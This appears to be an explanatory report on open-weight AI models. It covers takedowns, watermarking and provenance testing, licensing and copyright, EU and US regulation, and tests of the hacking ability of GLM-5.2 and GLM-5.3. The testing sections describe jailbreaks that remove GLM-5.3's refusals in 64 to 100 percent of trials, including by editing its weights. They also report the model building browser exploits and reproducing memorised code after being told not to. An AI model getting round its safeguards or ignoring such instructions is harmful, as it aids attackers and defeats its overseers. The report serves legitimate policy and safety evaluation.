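Once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall every copy. A hosting site can still take down its own pages, investigators can try to trace copies and derivatives, and the developer can enforce its licence. Governments can regulate the companies that publish, modify or use the model. These measures all work best against people who can be identified and located, and who have something to lose.

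### Removal from hosting platforms

Hugging Face can delete a model, disable access to it, or suspend the account that uploaded it. Its rules prohibit content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. Before uploading a model, users must also take steps to minimise the risk that it could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, according to a clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*.

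In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a modified version of GLM-5.3 whose maker had openly marketed it for offensive hacking. A month later Stokel-Walker found that the same maker still had several unrestricted models on the site, including another modified GLM-5.3 that anyone could get by accepting some conditions. Other accounts advertised models for attacks, and the makers of one of these models said it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

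The word "designed" makes the rule hard to apply, because a model without refusals will help with a cyberattack but also with anything else. If the decision depends on how a maker describes a model, the maker can rewrite the description. That criterion also does not explain why other models marketed for attacks stayed up. Hugging Face may not have looked at them. Casper and colleagues note that platforms struggle to find models that break their rules, because testing thousands of models takes a lot of computing and new ones arrive every day.

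A platform can recognise an exact copy of a banned file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single weight gives practically the same model a different hash, so hash matching catches only unaltered copies, and only on platforms that check for them.

Users can move models to another site faster than moderators can follow. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai, a site for image models, gave uploaders some notice when it banned models made to depict real people. Members of a Discord group of hundreds archived the banned models and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face, and some shared software that did this in batches. Large language models usually have much bigger files than image models, so fewer volunteers could afford to store and share a collection of them, but one willing host is enough to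 keep them available.

Removing a model from a site still makes it less convenient to get. The model no longer appears in the site's search results, and software that automatically downloads it from there stops working. This may deter someone who is merely curious, and it gives a company using the model a reason to ask what is wrong with it.

NVIDIA may soon own Hugging Face, the largest of these platforms. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) announced on September 3 that NVIDIA had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. The deal had not closed by December 4. *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it still needs regulatory clearance. The target of closing in the first half of 2027 is the same one that *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (Tech.eu, 2026) gave in September.

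Huang promised that the site would keep accepting models from every developer and would not favour Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has published more than 500 models there, so after the purchase it would moderate its competitors' models as well as its own. The announcement mentions improving safety and model evaluation but gives no policy on models without safeguards.

### Watermarks in the weights

A watermark could help investigators establish which model wrote a text. One common type slightly changes the model's choice of words. Before each token, software uses the preceding text and a secret key to divide the vocabulary into a favoured half and an unfavoured half, then raises the scores of the favoured tokens a little. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can count the favoured tokens. In unmarked text about half of them should be favoured. If *g* of *T* tokens are, the detector calculates:

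z = (*g* − *T*/2) ÷ √(*T*/4)

For a 200-token text with 130 favoured tokens, z is 30 ÷ 7.07, or about 4.2. About one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high by chance. Longer texts allow more confident results.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the software that watermarks its text by favouring certain tokens. Researchers therefore try to train this preference into the weights. *MarkTune* (2025) tested a watermark of this kind after three common modifications, with the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and a lower number usually means more fluent writing.

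| Version of the watermarked model | Marked texts detected | Perplexity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unmodified | 96.4% | 5.04 |
| Quantised to 8 bits | 75.4% | 5.27 |
| Pruned (a fifth of the weights set to zero) | 83.8% | 5.49 |
| Merged with another model | 58.4% | 5.18 |

If someone merged the model for ordinary reasons, the detector would thus miss two texts in five, and the model would lose almost no quality. The tests did not cover full fine-tuning of the finished model.

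Even with a 1% false positive rate, most of the texts a detector flags can be false alarms. Suppose an investigator screens 100,000 texts, of which 1,000 come from the merged model. The detector would correctly flag 584 of them and wrongly flag 990 of the other 99,000, so only 37% of the flagged texts would be the model's. With the unmodified model, the figure would still be only 49%. A stricter setting would produce fewer false alarms but miss more marked texts. A positive result is useful as one clue among several but is weak grounds for accusing anybody.

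Fine-tuning can weaken a watermark more in some kinds of text than in others. *OpenStamp* (2026), which tests watermarks through as many as 2,500 steps of further training, cites earlier work in which a watermark stayed strong in general text after instruction training but faded in the model's answers to instructions. A developer who tested the watermark only on news-style passages would miss that loss.

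Researchers have made progress on watermarks that survive merging. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) reports a training method that makes the watermark easier to detect in a merged model than in the fine-tuned models that were merged, without reducing the original model's performance. But people often make several changes in a row, such as merging a model, fine-tuning the result and then quantising it. Casper and colleagues know of no text watermark designed to survive such a sequence, and no standard test for one.

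A developer can also hide a pattern of tiny changes in the weights, using a different pattern for each recipient's copy. An investigator reads the pattern from the file rather than from the model's writing. This suits a leak like that of miqu, Mistral's watermarked model, where investigators want to know who passed on the file. The method does not help when the suspect model runs on somebody else's server, because the investigator cannot read the file.

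Few developers report using watermarks or other tracing methods. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten heavily downloaded model families from 2025 and found no mention of them, though some developers may use them without saying so. In the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Z.ai and Concordia AI accept that users can remove any label built into the weights.

### Tests of shared ancestry

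Investigators can sometimes trace a model that has no watermark, because training leaves its own mark. Two developers who train models separately begin with different random weights and end with different ones. A derivative begins with its parent's weights, and fine-tuning usually moves each of them only a little. The simplest comparison treats the weights of two models as lists, *a* and *b*:

similarity = Σ*ab* ÷ √(Σ*a*² × Σ*b*²)

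Suppose four weights in the parent are 0.30, −0.20, 0.50 and −0.40, and the same four in a suspected derivative are 0.31, −0.18, 0.49 and −0.41. Their cosine similarity is 0.999. For an unrelated model with weights of 0.40, 0.30, −0.10 and 0.20, it is −0.17. With only four weights, a high score could occur by chance. But a single matrix in a language model may hold 16.8 million weights, and two unrelated matrices of that size would usually score within 0.0005 of zero.

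*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) uses a more elaborate score based on the same principle, where 1 means a clear descendant and 0 means no relation. Quantised or LoRA-tuned versions of GPT-2 scored at least 0.996, fully fine-tuned or pruned versions scored at least 0.855, and independently trained models scored near zero. The gaps are wide, but the test used only three original models, all small by current standards.

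Besides fine-tuning a model, a person who wants to hide its origin can shuffle the units in a layer and rearrange their connections to match. The units have no natural order, so the model behaves identically, but its weights no longer line up with the parent's. An investigator who expects this can try to match the units again before comparing the weights. Casper and colleagues list deliberate disguise as an unsolved problem, along with merged models that have several parents.

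The comparison cannot detect distillation. In *Training Leaves Traces*, student models trained on another model's outputs came to agree with it more often, yet their ancestry score was about 0.002. That low score is correct, because a student inherits no weights. The method therefore cannot settle the American accusations that Chinese companies distilled hosted models.

Comparing two models' weights requires both files, so if a company offers a model only through an API, an investigator has to work from its answers. One method sends the same prompts to both models, counts how often they choose the same next token, and checks whether they agree more often than unrelated models do. *Witness Overlap* (2026) tested this method on 176 language models. The method recognised 146 of 160 true parent-and-derivative pairs and falsely matched one of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

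That is accurate enough to check one suspected model, but not to search a whole platform on its own. At the same error rate, comparing one base model with a million unrelated models would produce about 417 false matches, though the true number could be several times higher or lower because the estimate rests on a single error. Comparing every pair of Hugging Face's 3.27 million public models would take about 5.3 trillion comparisons. A search would therefore have to start with a short list of likely parents and confirm any match by another method. High agreement also does not show which model came first, so *Witness Overlap* addresses that in a separate step.

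*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test with firmer control over false matches. Language models memorise recent training examples slightly better than early ones, and developers normally shuffle the examples into a random order. A developer who kept a record of that order can check whether a suspect model has also memorised the later examples better. An unrelated model should show no such pattern. The developer can repeat the calculation with, for example, 999 random orders. If the true order fits better than all of them, an unrelated model would have had only a one in 1,000 chance of producing that result. However, only someone with the training record can run the test.

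A positive result from a tracing test identifies only a model's parent. This can support a licence claim or help researchers find derivatives that share a fault, but someone running a derivative at home doesn't have to submit it for testing.

### What a licence can do

Many open-weight licences restrict use. Some ban particular purposes, such as weapons development, and others set terms for large companies. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* review, Z.ai's own licence for GLM-5.3 follows the permissive MIT licence almost word for word and then adds conditions. Z.ai released the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash under the MIT licence. By September 2 users had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the full model 94,403 times. Flash is less than half the size, so the licence is probably not the main reason for the difference in downloads.

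Normally only the rights holder can sue over a broken licence, so a company that loses money to an attack made with a model cannot enforce the developer's ban on hacking. To sue, the developer has to learn of the breach, identify the person responsible and find a court with jurisdiction over them. Özcan and colleagues give the example of alleged Chinese military use of Meta's models, which Meta's terms forbade.

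An open-source licence gets much of its legal force from copyright. Copying a protected work without permission is illegal, and the licence grants permission on conditions. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a case about free software, a US appeals court held that someone who ignores such conditions can infringe copyright. This applies even to people who never signed anything, including anyone who got the file from a third party. If copyright does not protect a model's weights, those people may have no legal obligation to the developer.

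### Whether anyone owns the weights

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson of Princeton and Mark Lemley of Stanford argue that model weights are largely not copyrightable in the United States, which leaves it unclear whether developers have any rights in the weights to license. When they wrote, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over its terms of use, although users frequently broke them.

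Two American rulings support the view that copyright does not protect model weights, but neither decides the question. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court refused copyright to an alphabetical telephone directory because compiling it took work but no creativity. By that reasoning, spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training does not entitle a developer to copyright in the weights. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a work needs a human author. Weights may not meet that requirement, because engineers choose a model's design and training data, but an algorithm sets each weight to a value no engineer could predict.

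A developer could answer that people's choices shape the whole training run, and that photographers can hold copyright in an image without placing each grain. A court could also distinguish *Thaler*, because the machine's owner in that case said it had made the picture alone. The argument against copyright applies only to the weights, since copyright clearly protects the accompanying program code and documentation.

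The developer can also sue for breach of contract if someone clicks "accept" before downloading a model and then violates the terms. The agreement does not bind a person who gets the same file from another site or a torrent. Henderson and Lemley add that American courts may reject some contract claims as attempts to create a private copyright where federal law provides none.

A developer can get material removed even when its copyright is doubtful. American law shields a website from liability for its users' infringements if, among other things, it acts promptly on copyright notices, so the site has good reason to comply without deciding whether the copyright exists. Meta's notice to GitHub about LLaMA worked this way. On Hugging Face, an uploader can file an objection. The claimant then has 14 US business days to take legal action, but a developer that is unsure of its copyright may not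 want a judge to rule on it.

Trade secret law is a better fit for a model the developer keeps private. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act covers information that is valuable because others do not have it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Weights on guarded servers fit that description well, and the Act does not require a human author. The owner can sue anyone who steals the weights or acquires them knowing they were stolen. A developer that publishes its weights gives up this protection because they are no longer secret.

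A leak may also destroy trade secret protection. In the late 1990s, a program for breaking DVD encryption spread across the internet. The film and electronics industries' licensing body sued Andrew Bunner, one of many people who reposted it. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court lifted the injunction against him because so many people had copied the information by then that it was probably no longer secret.

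By the same reasoning, a developer could sue whoever first leaked its weights, and could perhaps stop early recipients if it acted within hours or days. Its case against later recipients would be much weaker once thousands of people had the file. Selling access to a derivative is riskier than keeping a copy at home, because a business is easy to find and its customers may ask where the model came from. The law is therefore most effective at keeping a leaked model out of reputable products.

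### European Union rules

The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models, including foreign companies that offer them in Europe. It lightens these duties for open-source models. To qualify, a provider has to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model freely. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences limited to research or noncommercial use, and licences that cap the number of users. A licence like Kimi K3's, which sets extra terms above certain revenues, would probably not qualify.

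The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to do harm on a large scale. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that the Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 to train Llama 3.1 405B.

| Duty of the model's provider | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
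|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators and for companies building on the model | Exempt | Required |
| Representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | Exempt | Required |
| Policy for complying with EU copyright law | Required | Required |
| Public summary of the training data | Required | Required |
| Risk evaluation and mitigation, cybersecurity and incident reports | Not required | Required |

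Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model can become the provider of the new version if the change significantly alters the model's capabilities or systemic risk. The suggested test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. This threshold is very high. For a derivative of the smallest LLaMA, it would be about 27,000 processor-hours, while Stanford's fine-tuning for Alpaca took 24.

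Even large modifications can stay below the compute threshold. Assuming the same compute per token, the extra training that turned Llama 2 into Code Llama took about a quarter of the compute used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of this. *The Open-Weight Paradox* calls this a blind spot, because the most dangerous modifications are among those that need the least compute.

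The threshold spares thousands of hobbyists and small companies from paperwork meant for large laboratories, though other rules may still apply to them. A company that puts a modified model into a product for screening job applicants must follow the Act's rules for high-risk systems once those take effect. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, can also make a company liable for a defective product that contains a modified model. The directive excludes open-source software supplied outside a business. European law is therefore hardest to apply to an anonymous person who uploads a model for free.

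### United States rules

In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, examined whether the government should restrict open weights, as an executive order by President Biden had asked. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare the marginal risk of open models with that of closed models and other tools, and be ready to act. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The NTIA's conclusion is now mainly of historical interest because it predates DeepSeek R1 and open-weight models that can build cyberattacks.

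California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. They have to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must also publish how they protect unreleased weights.

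The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models is stricter on this point. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days, whether or not anyone has been hurt. Neither regime would have covered LLaMA, because its largest version took roughly 5.5 × 10^23 operations to train, about 5% of the European threshold and 0.5% of the Californian one.

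Members of Congress had proposed three major bills on advanced AI by early December 2026, none of which is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

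For open weights, the important difference is timing. Approval before release comes while the developer still has the only copies. A later order to block the model can stop American companies from hosting or selling it, but people who already have the weights can keep using them. Liability is also difficult, because a court would have to decide whether the published model or someone else's changes to it caused the harm.

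### The dispute over restricting open weights

In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed an open letter in favour of open weights. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, co-wrote it. In his summary, open models spread power because start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on them without training their own, so leadership in AI does not belong to a few companies. The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face* reports that the letter also presented open weights as central to American leadership, and that OpenAI did not sign it.

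Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues against regulating model weights. "We don't regulate steel, we crash-test cars," he wrote. In his comparison, weights are the steel, a raw material with no users of its own. APIs are like parts suppliers. API providers have customers and terms of service and can watch for abuse, so the law can hold them to security standards. Finished products are the cars, and laws on health, finance and employment already cover them. Delangue warns that rules on weights would hurt users such as a laboratory adapting a model for rare diseases. But he does want companies to disclose any cyberattack by their AI agents and be held responsible for it.

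The comparison works well for businesses. Employment law applies to an employer that uses AI to reject applicants, whichever model it uses, and inspectors can visit its office. The comparison works less well for crime. Steel needs a factory before it becomes a car, but someone with weights, free software and a rented computer has a working tool the same day, and regulators have no product to test. Hacking is already a crime, as Delangue could point out, but police rarely catch hackers who work from another country.

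Hugging Face's experience is his best evidence. After American models refused to help investigate the July break-in, the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so the exposed credentials in the more than 17,000 records it analysed never left the company. This is a good argument for giving defenders capable models without strict refusals, but not necessarily for making every such model available to everyone.

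Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long been more worried about open models. He told a Senate hearing in July 2023 that small and medium-sized open models were useful to science, but that scaling them up was leading down a dangerous path. In a 2025 interview with Alex Kantrowitz, he called the distinction between open and closed models a "red herring" in commercial competition, because customers care about quality and somebody still has to host a large model.

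In Anthropic's latest evidence, Fasano and colleagues concluded that the weak safeguards on GLM-5.3 significantly increase the hacking ability available to criminals. The simple techniques that got past those safeguards did not work on Claude in the same tests. The researchers also wrote that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. According to their post, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview had already let selected defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 appeared.

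Each side stands to profit from its position. Hugging Face distributes open models, and Nvidia sells chips to the companies that run them. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models and lose business to cheaper open ones. The Next Web reports that these open models are increasingly displacing American models in US companies. Huang and Amodei may both be sincere, but neither is a neutral judge of how much risk is acceptable.

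Researchers without models to sell also disagree. Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, want openness to depend on capability and evidence, so that developers publish the most advanced models only after showing that they can mitigate the risks. They point out that one company can currently publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Their proposal needs a test that developers and governments would accept, and none exists yet. Casper and colleagues expect the right choice to differ between models, because publishing some models' weights may enable serious misuse, while withholding others may concentrate too much power.

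Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restrictions without a supervised alternative would push people towards tools that are harder to monitor. The evidence is indirect. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and 69% of organisations in a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that staff were using banned AI tools. These examples show that some people get round bans, but they don't measure how many people bans would deter, and a restriction can reduce harm even if some people evade it.

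The joint framework from Z.ai and Concordia AI is more cautious than might be expected from a company that publishes its best models. It recommends that safety measures start at a lower level of capability for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer cannot see or stop misuse after release. It also notes that the largest models take so much hardware and skill to run and modify that misuse will come mainly from well-resourced groups.

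### Models published abroad

No country can restrict open weights on its own. Delangue said in the summer that Chinese models made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the previous year, more than any other country's. If the United States had banned its own companies from publishing weights, GLM-5.3 would have appeared anyway. The ban would have left American businesses and researchers with fewer domestic models and done little to hinder attackers.

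US policymakers are debating whether to restrict the use of Chinese open-weight models. Hugging Face and other American companies, including cloud providers, would have to comply with an order to remove the models, but foreign sites could keep offering the files. Organisations that obey the law, such as hospitals and banks, would probably stop using a banned model, but criminal groups would have no reason to.

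China could do more, because it has authority over Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. According to Özcan and colleagues, its 2023 rules for generative AI apply to open and closed models alike but focus mostly on content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less on dangerous capabilities. No international agreement fills this gap.

Every copy of a model still needs hardware to run. GLM-5.3's files would fill at least ten processors with 80 GB of memory each, so most people who want the full model have to rent machines. Cloud companies can check who their customers are, but they don't normally see which model a customer is running. Gomes proposes chips that produce a tamper-proof record of their workloads, overseen by an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. This system would cover models that are already public, but replacing the chips now in use would take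 years. It would also let someone monitor private computing, and avoiding such monitoring is one reason people adopt open weights.

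## What harm has followed, and how it is measured

Restricting open weights hurts the people who use them honestly. Whether the restriction is still justified depends partly on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools. Direct evidence of harm is scarce, so most available measurements come from tests of what models can do.

### Marginal risk

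In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open models:

- name the threat, including who would attack whom and how
- describe the risk that already exists without open models
- describe the existing defences
- gather evidence of what open models add
- consider how easily people could defend against the addition
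- state the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

They concluded that research at the time was not good enough to establish the marginal risk of open models for many kinds of misuse. The quantity itself is simple to write down:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Criminals use phishing messages to trick people into giving away passwords or money. The number of victims depends on how many messages get past email filters and how many of the people who receive them are fooled. Suppose, for illustration, that a gang sends a million emails, filters stop 95% of them, and 0.2% of the people who receive the rest are fooled. The gang gets 100 victims. If a language model makes the messages convincing enough to fool 0.3%, it adds 50 victims, for a total of 150. If email companies then improve their filters to stop 97%, the total falls to 90, fewer than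 before the gang had the model.

After the LLaMA leak in March 2023, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish warned of large amounts of personalised spam and phishing. The threat was clear, but criminals had been writing such messages for decades, and ChatGPT had been available for three months. LLaMA also followed instructions poorly without fine-tuning.

Three years later, we still have no good measurement for testing Ladish's prediction. Bengio and colleagues consider the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail well documented, but note that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remains limited. Even a clear rise in AI-written spam would not settle the question, because the spammers could have used a hosted model.

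### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers often express the difference between open and closed models in months. They take an open model, find an earlier closed model with about the same score, and count the months between the two releases.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking skills. It puts the gap at 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

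AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. It set 18 at the level of a technical person with little security experience, 25 at the level of someone with one to three years in the field, 19 at three to ten years, and 8 at the level of an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier.

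AISI also built simulated computer networks in which a model had to carry out a whole attack. The attack on one of them takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

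AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks. It also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it was bad at long plans. The networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-protected company. But AISI did not adapt its set-up to get the most out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

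The open models were cheaper to run. A full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could buy about 71 runs with V4-Pro, though the extra runs would help only with steps the model sometimes gets right. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and someone who runs an open model privately pays for hardware instead.

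CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reached a similar result for GLM-5.2 in the same month. It combines many tests into one scale, on which 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten (NIST, 2026). If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance.

| Tester and subject | Open model | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
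|---|---|---|---:|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

A gap measured in months can change quickly because models do not improve at a steady rate. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking skill, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In one of Anthropic's tests, described in Activant Capital's *Cyber Risk is Going to Peak* (2026), Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. GLM-5.2 had caught up with Opus 4.6, a model from before the jump, and AISI warned that its results did not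 predict whether open models would make the same jump.

The first evidence suggested that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was worse than the best closed models at exploiting software flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that American and British testers jointly examined Kimi K3 in July. They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which a model tries to turn a known software flaw into an attack. The worst outcome for the target is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program they like. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the best closed models, with their safeguards turned off, achieved it on 20 tasks on average.

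### Tests of GLM-5.3

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, after a short delay for safety work. Z.ai, CAISI and Anthropic each ran ExploitBench on the model and got very different results. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's results, and Vonk reports those of CAISI and Anthropic.

| Test | Tester | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ExploitBench | Z.ai | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |
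| ExploitBench | CAISI | 61.1% | 100% (best US score) |
| ExploitBench | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts (Mythos Preview) |
| 100 tasks on open-source software | Anthropic | 4% | 6% (Mythos Preview) |
| ExploitGym | CAISI | 9.4% | 44.4% (best US score) |

Anthropic's figure of 50 in 410 is only 12%, far below CAISI's 61.1%, because the two count differently. Anthropic counted every attempt separately and accepted only complete attacks. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave partial credit. If each attempt had an independent 12.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three would succeed is:

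1 − (1 − 0.122)^3 ≈ 32%

Partial credit can raise a model's ExploitBench score substantially. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in Z.ai's tests, even though it never achieved arbitrary code execution in the joint American and British test. GLM-5.3's score of 61.1% therefore does not mean that it can break into 61.1% of targets.

Anthropic counted successes in 12.2% of GLM-5.3's attempts and 13.7% of Mythos Preview's. If the attempts were independent, two equally good models would often differ by about 2.3 percentage points by chance, so the test found no clear difference. The result on open-source software is based on even fewer successes, but it is more informative about older models, because both Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 scored zero.

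CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but judged it about four months behind the best American models. This assessment largely agrees with Anthropic's, though it sounds less alarming because the two used different comparisons. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with a model announced in April, about four months earlier, while CAISI compared it with the best models available. Open models had matched the April jump in capability after about the usual delay.

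GLM-5.3 was much further behind on ExploitGym, which covers 898 flaws that developers have since fixed, according to Anthropic. The flaws come from many open-source projects, including Linux and V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. ExploitBench, as Anthropic used it, covers only V8, so a good result there may be weak evidence of how a model would do on other software. In Z.ai's timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-building tasks in two hours, while Mythos 5 completed 181. After six hours the gap had widened, with 130 tasks completed by GLM-5.3 and 247 by Mythos 5.

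Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 as an attacker might. One of them set it to work for a day on a copy of a popular browser and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maker. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. The session would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

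The research group Epoch AI got a similar result with Firefox. It used GLM-5.3 to make a website that could copy files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it, without the user clicking anything. Epoch is not an AI developer, so its study is useful support for Anthropic's.

In a simulated world, Anthropic tried three ways of getting around GLM-5.3's refusals, 50 times each. They worked in 64%, 92% and 100% of trials, the range that Fasano and colleagues reported. With 50 trials, the 64% figure has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The method that worked in every trial required changing the model's weights. After that change, the model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and did no worse on science questions.

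The security company Irregular asked the official, unmodified version of GLM-5.3 to carry out 13 simulated multi-stage attacks (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). The model refused none of them and completed three at least once. Irregular had never recorded a better result for an open-weight model, although GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models (AsiaOne, 2026, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*).

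Irregular also found a problem that affects many such measurements. It planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had used its memory of the original code, sometimes as an early clue and sometimes to confirm what it had already found. Spotting changes to memorized code is easier than finding a flaw in unfamiliar code, so scores on public code are a poor guide to performance on a company's private software. Turning off internet access does not help, because the code is in the training data. In separate tests, the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular told it not to. Irregular has seen closed models rely on memory too, so this does not necessarily distort the comparison between open and closed models.

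Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and Vonk points out that Anthropic ends its post by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors and does not mention Z.ai's two-week delay. However, the measurements do not look inflated. CAISI gave GLM-5.3 a higher score on ExploitBench than Z.ai had. CAISI is part of the US government, which has its own rivalry with China, but Japan's AI Safety Institute found a similar improvement. In the institute's tests, GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

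GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 is a better guide to marginal risk than its distance from Mythos Preview, because most criminals had no access to Mythos Preview. They could already run GLM-5.2 freely, which scored 24.4% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's tests, less than half of GLM-5.3's score. They could also try to trick a hosted model, at the risk of losing their accounts. GLM-5.3 therefore gave the public a much better tool for building attacks. How much harm it adds depends on whether difficulty building attacks was what held criminals back.

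### The argument over GLM-5.3's effects

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued on October 6 that little harm had followed the release of GLM-5.3's weights. He wrote that the model had reached the level that made Mythos Preview seem so dangerous, but more than a month after the release there was little public evidence that much had changed. He thought the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April. He expected that there would have been more attacks, but that this would have been "an acceleration" in risk rather than a sudden change in its scale.

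Lambert was responding to some strong predictions. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had written more cautiously that the consequences "could be severe" if such abilities spread. After Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models this good at hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Lambert also expected an acceleration, so he and Brockman disagree partly about how bad it would be.

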